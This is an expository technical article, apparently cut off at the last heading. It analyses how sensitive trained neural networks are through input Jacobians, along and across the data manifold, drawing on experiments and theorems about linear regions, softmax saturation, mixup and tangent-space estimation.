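# Sensitivity of trained neural networks on and off the data manifold

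## Sensitivity, the input Jacobian and the data manifold

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Its sensitivity at an input is how much the output changes when that input changes a little. In trained networks, sensitivity tends to be low near the training data and higher at points between them, and it can be high at a data point in directions that lead away from anything resembling real data. This pattern bears on why tiny alterations can fool an image classifier, how well a network will do with new examples, and whether a program could flag an input unlike the ones in training.

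To state the pattern exactly, we need a matrix of derivatives to measure sensitivity and some elementary geometry to define "on" and "off" the data.

### The input Jacobian

A network maps an input $x$ with $D$ entries to an output $f(x)$ with $n$ entries. The input Jacobian $J(x)$ is the $n \times D$ matrix with entries $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Each row is an input gradient, the derivative of one output with respect to the input. The derivative of the training loss with respect to the input is also called an input gradient. If the input moves by a small vector $\Delta$, the output moves by roughly $J\Delta$.

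The usual way to boil the matrix down to one number is the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, justify the choice with a short calculation. Let $\Delta$ be Gaussian noise with independent entries, each of mean zero and variance $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,k} J_{ij}J_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\Delta_k]$$

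$$= \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \varepsilon\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\Delta_k]$ equals $\varepsilon$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise. The squared norm is therefore the expected squared movement of the output per unit of noise variance.

That is an average over directions, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose a network with 3,072 inputs responds to one direction with a gain of 10 and ignores all the others. Noise of variance $\varepsilon$ in each input has an expected squared length of $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$ and moves the output by an expected squared distance of $100\,\varepsilon$. A perturbation of the same length along the one sensitive direction produces a squared movement 3,072 times larger. Someone designing an adversarial perturbation, a small input change meant to alter the network's prediction, looks for such directions. Adversarial training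 trains the network on inputs with these perturbations and their correct labels. A robust model is a network whose output changes little under small perturbations, whether because of adversarial training or some other method.

### Linear regions, logits and softmax

Much of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. At any input, each unit is therefore either on (slope one) or off (slope zero). Novak and colleagues record these states as a code with a 1 or a 0 for each unit. Inputs that share a code lie in the same linear region, a part of input space in which the whole network computes a single affine function $Ax+b$. The Jacobian there is the constant matrix $A$, and it changes only when the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. The number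 of switches along a path is another measure of sensitivity. It shows how often the slope changes, whereas the Jacobian norm shows how steep the function is.

A classifier's last layer produces logits, one unbounded score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$. It matters a good deal which of the two one differentiates. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}\right),$$

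and this vanishes as $p_i$ approaches either 0 or 1, however steep the logits are. Novak and colleagues show that if all the logit gradients have about the same size, the gradient of the correct class's probability $p$ scales as $p(1-p)$, up to a small constant factor. At $p = 0.5$ that product is 0.25, and at $p = 0.999$ it is about 0.001. So the probabilities can look 250 times less sensitive at a confidently classified image than at an ambiguous one while the logits are equally steep at both. An image that the network classifies confidently and wrongly gets the same small value.

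Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities after finding that the Jacobian of the logits was less predictive of test performance. That was reasonable for their purpose, but high confidence shrinks the Jacobian of the probabilities, and networks are usually most confident at their training points. A comparison between training points and other points will therefore partly reflect this shrinkage.

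### The manifold hypothesis

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a much lower-dimensional set called the data manifold, a smooth and generally curved surface that may have far more than two dimensions. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) work with a case where the manifold is known. Each dSprites image shows a simple shape, such as a heart. The heart's size, orientation and two position coordinates determine the image, so the heart images form a four-dimensional manifold inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

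Nobody has such a list for photographs. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, give the two standard arguments that a manifold exists anyway. Slightly changing the contrast or brightness of any natural image gives a close neighbour, and randomly drawn pixels hardly ever make a meaningful picture. These arguments suggest a manifold but don't prove there is one. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, still describe the manifold hypothesis as debated. A single surface is probably also too simple a description. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports that in common image datasets the classes lie on disconnected pieces, and that the estimated dimension varies between classes in all but one of the datasets.

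The tangent space at a point $x$ of a $d$-dimensional manifold is the flat $d$-dimensional space that touches the manifold there. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define it through a local parametrization, a function $u$ that maps $d$ free coordinates to a data point. The $d$ columns of the derivative matrix of $u$ span the tangent space. For an image of a heart in dSprites, one tangent direction is the pixel-by-pixel difference between that image and one with the same heart moved very slightly to the right. A normal direction is perpendicular to every tangent direction, and there are $D-d$ independent normal directions. Brightening a single background pixel well away from the heart's outline is a normal direction, because slightly shifting, turning or resizing the heart leaves that pixel unchanged.

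To split a vector into its two parts, put an orthonormal basis of the tangent space into the columns of a matrix $Q$. The projection onto the tangent space is $P_T = QQ^\top$ and the projection onto the normal space is $P_N = I - QQ^\top$. Any vector $v$ is the sum of $P_T v$ and $P_N v$, and because the parts are perpendicular their squared lengths add up. The same holds for each row of the Jacobian:

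$$\|J\|_F^2 = \|JP_T\|_F^2 + \|JP_N\|_F^2 .$$

With photographs researchers have to estimate $Q$ from the data, which is harder than it sounds.

All of this holds only locally. A tangent step of length $h$ stays on the manifold only to first order, and leaves it by an amount that grows as $h^2$ times the curvature. Normal steps are limited by the reach, which Koulakis and Seibold explain as the largest radius within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. Beyond the reach, there may be no single data point from which an input has departed.

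### How many dimensions image data have

The simplest evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a data set varies most. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) applies PCA to two standard data sets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values each. For MNIST, 86 components account for 90% of the variance and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, 98 components account for 90% and 216 account for 95%.

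PCA fits a flat space big enough to hold the data, and a curved manifold may need a flat space with many more dimensions than its own. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, give the extreme example of the curve $t \mapsto (\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t)$, which is one-dimensional but has 98 dimensions according to a probabilistic version of PCA. The same method assigned 136 dimensions to artificial images of blurred blobs that had only ten degrees of freedom. This happens with images because a shape sliding across the frame lights up new pixels, so the flat space keeps growing although only one coordinate has changed.

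PCA also gives one set of directions for the whole collection, whereas the tangent space changes from image to image. A direction inside the 86-component space can therefore be normal to the manifold at a particular handwritten 7. A direction outside that space carries little variance, but not necessarily none, so it may still have a tangent component at some images.

Local methods avoid the flat space, but their estimates differ widely. From the distances between neighbouring images, Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each. Stanczuk and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and their estimates for MNIST ranged from 66 dimensions for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Part of the gap arises because neighbour-based methods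 are known to underestimate dimension. In Stanczuk and colleagues' experiments, these methods gave 34 to 40 dimensions for synthetic images that had 100, and Schulte and Rügamer find that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The low figures are therefore best read as lower bounds. The dimension of MNIST remains uncertain by a factor of ten, though even 152 is less than a fifth of its 784 pixels.

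### Random noise is almost all normal

If there are few tangent directions, random noise lies mostly outside the tangent space. Gaussian noise $\Delta$ with variance $\varepsilon$ per entry has expected squared length $\varepsilon D$. Its tangent part has expected squared length $\varepsilon$ times the trace of $P_T$, which is $\varepsilon d$, so the tangent share is $d/D$ on average. With 100 tangent directions among CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the share is 3.3%, with a standard deviation across draws of under half a percentage point. With 26 tangent directions, the top of the neighbour-based range, it would be below 1%.

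The low dimensionality of data also matters in the design of image generators. *Back to Basics* (2025) describes a toy experiment in which a network with layers only 256 units wide had to generate low-dimensional data embedded in a 512-dimensional space. The network succeeded when trained to predict the clean data but failed completely when trained to predict the noise, because noise fills all 512 dimensions and the layers were too narrow to represent them all.

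As a measure of the response to noise, $\|J\|_F$ therefore mostly reflects sensitivity along normal directions. The CIFAR-10 example has 2,972 normal directions and 100 tangent ones, so the tangent part of the squared norm can match the normal part only if the network's typical gain is about five and a half times as large along a tangent direction as along a normal one. Each part has to be divided by its number of directions to show which kind of direction is typically steeper.

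### Three senses of "off the manifold", and two claims

Researchers use the phrase "off the manifold" for three different things.

- A location between training points. Average a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 pixel by pixel, and the result is a grey double exposure that nobody would write.
- A direction perpendicular to the data at a data point. Add faint static to a photograph of a dog. The picture has barely moved and still shows the dog, but nearly all of the movement is normal.
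- An input unlike any training data. Give a digit classifier a photograph of a shirt. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a source other than the one that supplied the training data.

A point can be off the manifold in one sense but not in another. The midpoint between two almost identical 3s is practically on the manifold. An image of a shirt is a natural image and lies on a manifold of shirts, which has its own tangent directions. Applying evidence about one sense to another therefore requires an argument.

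Two claims about trained networks are also easy to confuse. The location claim is that a network is steeper at inputs between training points than at the training points themselves. Novak and colleagues support it with measurements along paths through MNIST digits. The direction claim is that, at a single input, the network is steeper perpendicular to the manifold than along it. Melamed and colleagues prove something close to this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a linear subspace. They show that the gradient has a large component perpendicular to the subspace, but their bound does not determine the size of the component along it.

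A toy case shows that neither claim implies the other. Let the manifold be the horizontal axis of a plane, with a training point at $(0,0)$ labelled 0 and another at $(1,0)$ labelled 1. The function $f(a,b) = 3a^2 - 2a^3 + cb$ fits both labels for any $c$, since $b = 0$ at both points. Its slope along the axis is zero at the training points and 1.5 halfway between them, and its slope across the axis is $c$ everywhere. Both claims hold when $c = 1$, but only the location claim holds when $c = 0$. The function $f(a,b) = a + 2b$ also fits the labels, but it satisfies only the direction claim, because its gradient is the same at every point and its slope is twice as large across the axis as along it.

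The direction claim also does not hold for every kind of training. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) report the reverse in robust models, which are less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. They call this property "off-manifold robustness".

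## How sensitivity changes between training points

The claim that trained networks are steeper between training points than at them comes in large part from a 2018 experiment by Novak and colleagues on small networks and handwritten digits. The measurements are clear, but it is harder to draw conclusions about the networks from them, because any accurate classifier would show part of the pattern and part of it comes from the softmax.

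### The ellipse experiment

Novak and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 20 layers of 200 ReLUs on MNIST until it classified all the training images correctly. They trained the network 128 times and averaged the measurements. They rescaled the 784 pixel values of each image to have mean zero and variance one, which puts every image at a distance of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the origin.

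Novak and colleagues then measured sensitivity along three kinds of closed path, at about a million points on each. The first is a random ellipse, $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of Gaussian noise and $\theta$ runs from $0$ to $2\pi$. Every image on this path is noise, with about the same vector length as an image of a real digit. The second is an ellipse through three training images of different digits, and the third is an ellipse through three training images of the same digit. To construct the second and third paths, they mapped the three images to the corners of an equilateral triangle, drew the circle through the corners, and mapped that circle back into the space of images.

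A little algebra shows what the images along the way look like. Halfway between images $A$ and $B$, the ellipse passes through

$$\tfrac{2}{3}A + \tfrac{2}{3}B - \tfrac{1}{3}C,$$

which is a double exposure of two digits with a faint negative of the third. That is odder than the plain average of $A$ and $B$, but it has an advantage. If the three images are equally similar to one another, every point on the ellipse has the same length as the images themselves, whereas the plain average is shorter. The networks had no bias terms, so halving an input halves its logits, and a shorter input would have received a less confident prediction for that reason alone.

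Novak and colleagues recorded the norm of the probability Jacobian and the number of unit switches, or transitions, per step along the path. On the ellipses through training images, both measures drop sharply near the images and rise between them, reaching higher values between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. On the random ellipses, both stay level.

The level profile is little evidence that sensitivity is constant along a random ellipse, because the average over many runs would be roughly flat for any network, even one with sharp peaks and dips in every run. Each run had its own random ellipse, and when $a$ and $b$ are Gaussian, the point at angle $\theta$ has the same distribution for every $\theta$. On the other ellipses, the training images always sit at the same three angles, so the dips line up and remain in the average. The random ellipses do provide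 a baseline, the typical sensitivity at inputs unrelated to digits.

To picture the same effect in two dimensions, Novak and colleagues trained a network with 15 layers of 300 units (ReLUs capped at 6) for 262,144 steps on randomly shifted, flipped and rotated digits. They laid a plane through three training images and drew every line on it where a unit in the last hidden layer switches. Training rearranged the lines a great deal, leaving them very unevenly spread across the plane, with relatively few around the three training images.

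### The slope budget

Some of the steepness between digits follows from arithmetic. Suppose two images of different digits are 10 units apart, and the probability of the first digit falls from 1 to 0 between them. The average slope is 0.1 however the probability falls. If the probability is constant for 3 units at each end, it must fall from 1 to 0 over the middle 4 units, where the average slope is 0.25. An accurate classifier must be steep somewhere on a path between classes, and the flatter it is around the training images, the steeper it must be in the middle.

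The budget is a lower bound on the Jacobian norm, because it covers only the slope along the path, while the norm also includes the response in every other direction. The budget also doesn't require sensitivity to dip at the training images, since a constant slope of 0.1 would satisfy it exactly.

The ellipse through three images of the same digit is a better test because the budget is zero there. A network could output the same probabilities all the way from one handwritten 3 to the next. Sensitivity rises less on this ellipse, as the budget argument predicts, and any remaining rise must have another explanation.

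If the network takes the blend of two 3s for an 8, however, the probability of a 3 has to fall and then recover, so the budget applies twice. This is a minor concern with MNIST, where a mixture of two 3s tends to look like a 3. Novak and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more complex data. A mixture of two photographs of dogs, for example, usually does not look like a photograph of a dog.

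### Softmax saturation

The same-digit ellipse does not address the second problem, the shrinkage of the probability Jacobian at high confidence. Suppose the logits change at a constant rate along the 10-unit path. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the slope of $z$, the difference between the two logits. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01, $z$ falls from 4.6 to −4.6, or 0.92 per unit. The slope of $p$ is then 0.23 in the middle, where $p(1-p) = 0.25$, but only 0.009 at the ends, where $p(1-p) = 0.0099$. The probabilities therefore change about 25 times as fast midway between the images as at them, even though the logits change at the same rate throughout.

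The same thing can happen between two images of one digit. If $p$ is 0.9999 at two training 3s and falls to 0.99 halfway between them, $p(1-p)$ rises 99-fold, although the network never comes close to changing its prediction. The rise would be larger if $p$ fell to 0.5. So saturation alone could produce dips on both kinds of ellipse, in the observed order of size.

Another part of Novak and colleagues' work suggests that saturation really is this important. Their $p(1-p)$ rule, which assumes logit gradients of similar size everywhere, comes with explicit bounds. For $n$ classes, with $M$ the average squared length of one logit's gradient,

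$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}M}\;p(1-p) \;\lesssim\; \|J_y\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{2M}\;p(1-p),$$

where $J_y$ is the row of the probability Jacobian for the correct class. With ten classes the upper bound is only 1.34 times the lower one, so $p$ nearly determines the answer. When they compared the bounds with 1,000 test images on a trained CIFAR-10 network, the measured values followed them closely. Among those images, then, variation in the logit slope seems to have mattered much less than confidence did. Whether the same is true of the strange images halfway round an ellipse is a separate question, which the comparison does not settle.

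The transition count measures how often hidden units switch, which the softmax doesn't affect. Transitions also become rarer near training images, so the hidden layers behave differently there and the dip can't be purely an artefact of the softmax.

But the number of transitions measures how often the slope changes, not how steep it is. The logits may be steep where there are few transitions, and many tiny changes of slope may add up to almost nothing. A unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero also counts as much as any other.

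Measuring the Jacobian of the logits along the same ellipses would settle the matter. The closest measurement is in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). They trained a small ReLU network on MNIST, computed the matrix $A$ of each linear region on a plane through the input space, and coloured the region by the norm of $A$, which measures the slope before the softmax. The norms were highest around the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. This supports the location claim for logits, at least for paths that cross between classes. However, the result covers only one kind of network, whose starting weights were multiplied by eight to delay generalization, and it doesn't show what happens between two images of the same class.

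Recent studies measure Jacobians in much larger models, but at real images. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) is typical. It reports that, at images from the ImageNet validation set, the image encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrate their sensitivity in a few input directions, while Barlow Twins spreads it evenly. Encoders output features without a softmax, so running the same computation along an ellipse would avoid the saturation problem. There still appears to be no such result for modern convolutional networks or transformers.

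### Linear regions move away from the data late in training

The low transition density near training images develops during training. Humayun and colleagues tracked it with a measure they call local complexity. They place 50 points around an image by stepping 0.005 in each direction along 25 random perpendicular axes. Then, layer by layer, they count the units whose input changes sign among these points. A high count means many boundaries between linear regions pass close to the image.

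In most of their networks, the count first falls, then rises until about when the network fits its training data, and then falls again. During the rise, the count can be higher around training images than around test images. The final fall, which they call region migration, came late. In a network with 4 layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 MNIST images, it began after roughly 10,000 steps, about when the network started to classify adversarial examples correctly.

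A network that has just reached 100% training accuracy may therefore have more boundaries near its training images than it had earlier. The network in Novak and colleagues' two-dimensional picture had trained for 262,144 steps, far beyond the point where migration began in Humayun and colleagues' MNIST network, although the two networks differ in architecture and optimizer.

Humayun and colleagues also found that the count fell around random points. To see where the boundaries had gone, they computed them exactly on a plane through three training images. The boundaries had concentrated around the decision boundary, leaving large linear regions around the images. That makes sense for a classifier, which needs to bend where one class gives way to another but not much elsewhere. It doesn't explain the timing, and Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory for it.

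They observed the late fall in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with shortcut connections) trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and in a 12-layer GPT-style transformer trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. For the transformer, they measured the count in the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent text inside the model.

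However, Humayun and colleagues left batch normalization out of all these experiments, which is a serious restriction because many image networks use it. Batch normalization rescales the inputs to each unit according to their mean and variance over a batch of training examples. They show that it pulls the switching boundaries towards the training data. When they added it to the CIFAR-10 network, migration became weaker. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet data, the count kept rising, with no sign of migration. The pattern in the ellipse experiment may therefore be weaker in networks with batch normalization, or absent when measured by transitions.

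*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) partly explains the timing. Early in training, the weights of a wide network barely move from their starting values, so the density of regions barely changes either. Later, under further assumptions, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) sets an upper bound on the density. In the paper's experiments, stronger weight decay typically led to lower density. In Humayun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, however, weight decay sped up migration at some strengths and delayed it at others.

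### Plateaus or blending in theory

A network's output might stay nearly constant around each training point and switch abruptly somewhere in between, or it might change evenly from one label to the next. There are theorems about this for networks with one input and one hidden layer.

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) studies all such ReLU networks that fit a set of points exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting the biases and one extra linear term. Earlier work had shown that these networks compute the piecewise linear functions that fit the points with the least total change in slope. If $f$ has slope 0, then 1, then 0 again, its total change in slope is 2.

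Hanin's theorem describes these functions on each interval between neighbouring points. It uses the sign of $s_i - s_{i-1}$ at each point $i$, where the points are in order and $s_i$ is the slope of the straight line from point $i$ to point $i+1$. If two neighbouring points have opposite signs, or either sign is zero, the function must be a straight line between them. If both signs are positive the function must be convex there, and if both are negative it must be concave, in each case within limits that the adjacent lines set.

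For example, in a toy classification problem with inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and labels 0, 0, 1, 1, the slopes between neighboring points are 0, 1, 0, so the slope rises at the second point and falls at the third. The only solution is flat, then a straight ramp across the whole gap between the two classes, then flat again. With labels 0, 1, 0, 1, the solution is a zigzag whose slope has size 1 everywhere, so sensitivity does not dip at the training points.

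With labels 1, 0, 0, 1, the slope now goes up at both middle points, and the theorem allows more than one solution. The function can go down to 0, stay flat between the two points labelled 0, and go up again, which forms a plateau. Or it can continue down past the first of them, reach −0.5 halfway, and come back up through the second, which forms a spike. Both have a total change of slope of 2, so they satisfy the small-weights criterion equally well. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) finds that its minimum-norm interpolant forms a spike in such places, with a single kink where the plateau would need two. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies penalties that favour the fewest kinks, which also select the spike. A preference for simple functions therefore doesn't guarantee that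 the function will be flat between two points with the same label.

However, Hanin proves that a minimum-norm interpolant is never steeper than the steepest straight line between two neighbouring data points. If the labels come from a function with slope at most $L$ and the $m$ inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the interpolant differs from that function by at most $2L/m$ anywhere in that range.

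In the first toy example the kinks fall exactly on training points, whereas the trained networks in the ellipse experiment had the fewest kinks there. The theorem concerns exact fits to numerical labels, but a classifier's logits only need to have the correct sign and be far from zero. In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) study one-dimensional classification into two classes under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose a network with $r$ hidden units can produce the true labels, so that the labels change at most $r$ times. With a wide enough network and a suitable (rather unusual) choice of starting weights, training very probably ends with at most $32r + 67$ linear regions. For $r = 1$ that is 99 regions, whether there are a thousand training points or a million, so most training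 points cannot have kinks of their own.

Their theorem also shows how plateaus and blending can coexist. As the loss goes to zero, the logits must grow without limit, but the weights settle into a fixed direction, so the logit function stops changing shape while its scale keeps growing. Where the logit difference has slope $c$ around the decision boundary, the zone in which $p$ lies between 0.01 and 0.99 is about $9.2/c$ wide, so doubling the logits halves its width. After long training, the probabilities look like plateaus with an abrupt change between them, although the underlying logits may change gradually.

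When several slightly different inputs share one target, as noisy copies of a training point do and as the first two points in the toy example do, the minimum-norm solution can form a literal plateau, staying flat across them. *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* (2023) proves that when networks learn to recover clean one-dimensional data from noisy inputs, the minimum-norm solution moves inputs towards the clean training points.

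Theoretical results for many input dimensions describe the learned function's shape in less detail. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the error of minimum-norm interpolants on a ball in $d$ dimensions when the training points leave only small gaps. Image datasets are far too sparse in their input space to meet this condition.

### Plateaus and blending in trained networks

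Measurements on real networks mostly support plateaus, at least for the predicted label. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured how sharply the loss changed along a sequence of increasingly strong alterations to each training image, such as changes of colour. Some of the training images had deliberately wrong labels. Large networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large volume around such an image, contrary to a common expectation that they would fit it with a narrow spike and return to the right answer close by. Smaller networks that were just big enough to fit the data fitted it sharply.

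This is good evidence that plateaus exist and that they widen with the size of the network. It doesn't show that the logits are flat, because the gradient of the loss also saturates, shrinking with $1-p$. The alterations also stay close to the manifold rather than leading towards another training image.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) updates the evidence with convolutional networks and vision transformers, and reports that how far one can move from a training image before the prediction changes generally increases during training. However, the network's output can still change considerably within that distance, because the probability of the predicted class can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label.

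Mixup is a training method designed to replace plateaus with blending. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train a network on mixtures of randomly chosen pairs of examples,

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where each label $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. They draw $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a symmetric distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ all proportions are equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows the mixtures cluster around half and half.

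Zhang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and one with mixup, at points between random pairs of training images. The network with ordinary training more often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its input gradients were larger. The first finding doesn't fit well with a picture in which the probabilities stay nearly constant around each image and change sharply once in between. A network may predict "frog" partway between a cat and a lorry, and its probabilities then change more than a direct switch from cat to lorry requires. Mixup also reduced the test error of one ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

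Logits and probabilities can have opposite sensitivity profiles, as mixup shows. A network that matched the mixup targets exactly would have a constant probability slope of 0.1 along the 10-unit path from earlier. Its logit slope would have to be $0.1/(p(1-p))$, which is 0.4 at the midpoint and rises toward the training images at either end, reaching about 10 where $p = 0.99$.

Zhang and colleagues tested mixup on CIFAR-10 with half of the training labels replaced by random ones. By the end of ordinary training, the network had fitted nearly all of the corrupted labels, with an error of 0.64% on them, and its test error was 44.6%. With mixup at $\alpha = 32$, the error on the corrupted labels was 85.71% and the test error was 12.7%. A network can give a mislabelled image its own plateau only if no other targets constrain the surrounding space, and mixup fills that space with targets that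 contradict the plateau. Mixup also worsened the fit to the correct labels, raising training error on them from 0.26% to 5.84%.

### Test images lie outside the convex hull

All of this concerns paths between training points, but new images may never lie there. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training set and argues that it almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

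They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d = 100$, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the number of points needed also grows at least exponentially with $d$ for other families of distributions.

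The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the dimension of the data manifold. Balestriero and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, for which this number still grows exponentially with the dimension of the flat space.

Test images also mostly fall outside the convex hull of the training images when they are represented by a network's features instead of pixels, unless only a few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected subsets of the 512 features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The figure fell to 21% with 20 features and zero with 30. For ImageNet, the figures were 90%, 26% and 1%.

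This limits what we can infer from straight paths between training images. Every such path runs inside the hull, and test images lie outside it, so a network's behaviour on the path is not a sample of its behaviour on new data. The ellipses of Novak and colleagues differ slightly because they immediately leave the triangle formed by their three images, as the negative weight on the third image shows. However, the images on these ellipses are also easy to tell apart from test images.

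The conclusion that networks don't interpolate in any useful sense is much less secure. If the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle always falls outside the polygon they span, however many there are, yet it may be very close to two neighbours with the same label. Predicting its label counts as extrapolation by the convex-hull definition, but a method that copied the label of the nearest training point would get it right. The hull is defined in the flat space around the data, so a point outside it can still be well surrounded by training points along the manifold.

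*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) confirms that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, though not very far outside. A network's decision boundaries form inside the hull and extend beyond it, and they have limited room to change direction over such a short distance. If a plateau around a training image extends past the edge of the hull, it can cover a nearby test image whether or not that image counts as interpolation.

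## Splitting sensitivity into directions along and off the manifold

Measurements along paths between training images can test only the location claim. To test the direction claim, that a network's output changes faster in directions off the manifold than along it, researchers estimate the tangent space at an image, project the Jacobian onto that space and its orthogonal complement, and compare the two parts. Choices in how to estimate the tangent space and how to compare the parts can reverse the result.

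### Estimating the tangent space

The simplest method uses transformations already known to produce valid images. For a handwritten 7, horizontal and vertical shifts, a rotation and a change of size give four tangent directions, as they do for the dSprites hearts. But handwriting also varies in slant, stroke width and style, and the projection treats every direction missing from the list as normal to the manifold. The shift also has to be small compared with the detail in the image. If a vertical pen stroke is one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel leaves no overlap with the original, so the difference between the two images approximates the derivative poorly.

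Local PCA estimates the directions along the manifold at an image by finding the directions in which its nearest neighbours differ most from it. With $n$ neighbours it can find at most $n$ directions, so a high-dimensional manifold requires many neighbours, and the more distant ones lie further from the tangent space because the manifold curves. On a circle of radius $R$, a neighbour at distance $h$ lies $h^2/(2R)$ off the tangent line, which is a quarter of $h$ when $h = R/2$.

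Real neighbours may be too far away, but a generative model can supply closer ones. *GeoEdit* (2026) slightly perturbs the random noise from which a diffusion model generated an image, generates a new image from each perturbed copy, and applies PCA to the results. Its error bound still includes a term for the geometry of the manifold. The directions it finds also belong to the model's manifold, which may differ from the real one.

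Most measurements on classifiers use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into $k$ numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The decoder parametrizes the manifold, so the columns of its derivative matrix span the tangent space. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that this holds exactly for an autoencoder with no reconstruction error. For a real autoencoder, the paper takes the singular value decomposition of the derivative matrix and keeps the directions with the $d$ largest singular values. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) also keeps only the dominant directions, because errors enter at several stages.

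Autoencoders tend to blur images, and the detail they lose lies outside the estimated tangent space. A network that responds to the texture of fur may therefore appear to respond off the manifold. A larger $k$ reduces the blur but also enlarges the tangent space. If $k$ reaches the number of pixels, every direction is tangent and the measurement is meaningless.

A diffusion model can find the normal directions instead, because it estimates the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy data. Close to the manifold, the density rises most steeply towards it, so the score points along a normal direction. Stanczuk and colleagues make many slightly noisy copies of an image, compute the score at each, and use the scores as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix are large for normal directions and small for tangent ones. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that the tangent part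 of the score becomes negligible as the noise goes to zero. But at any practical noise level, a density that varies along the manifold gives the score some tangent component. This can blur the gap between large and small singular values, and a cutoff in the wrong place gives the wrong dimension for the manifold.

### Total share or share per direction

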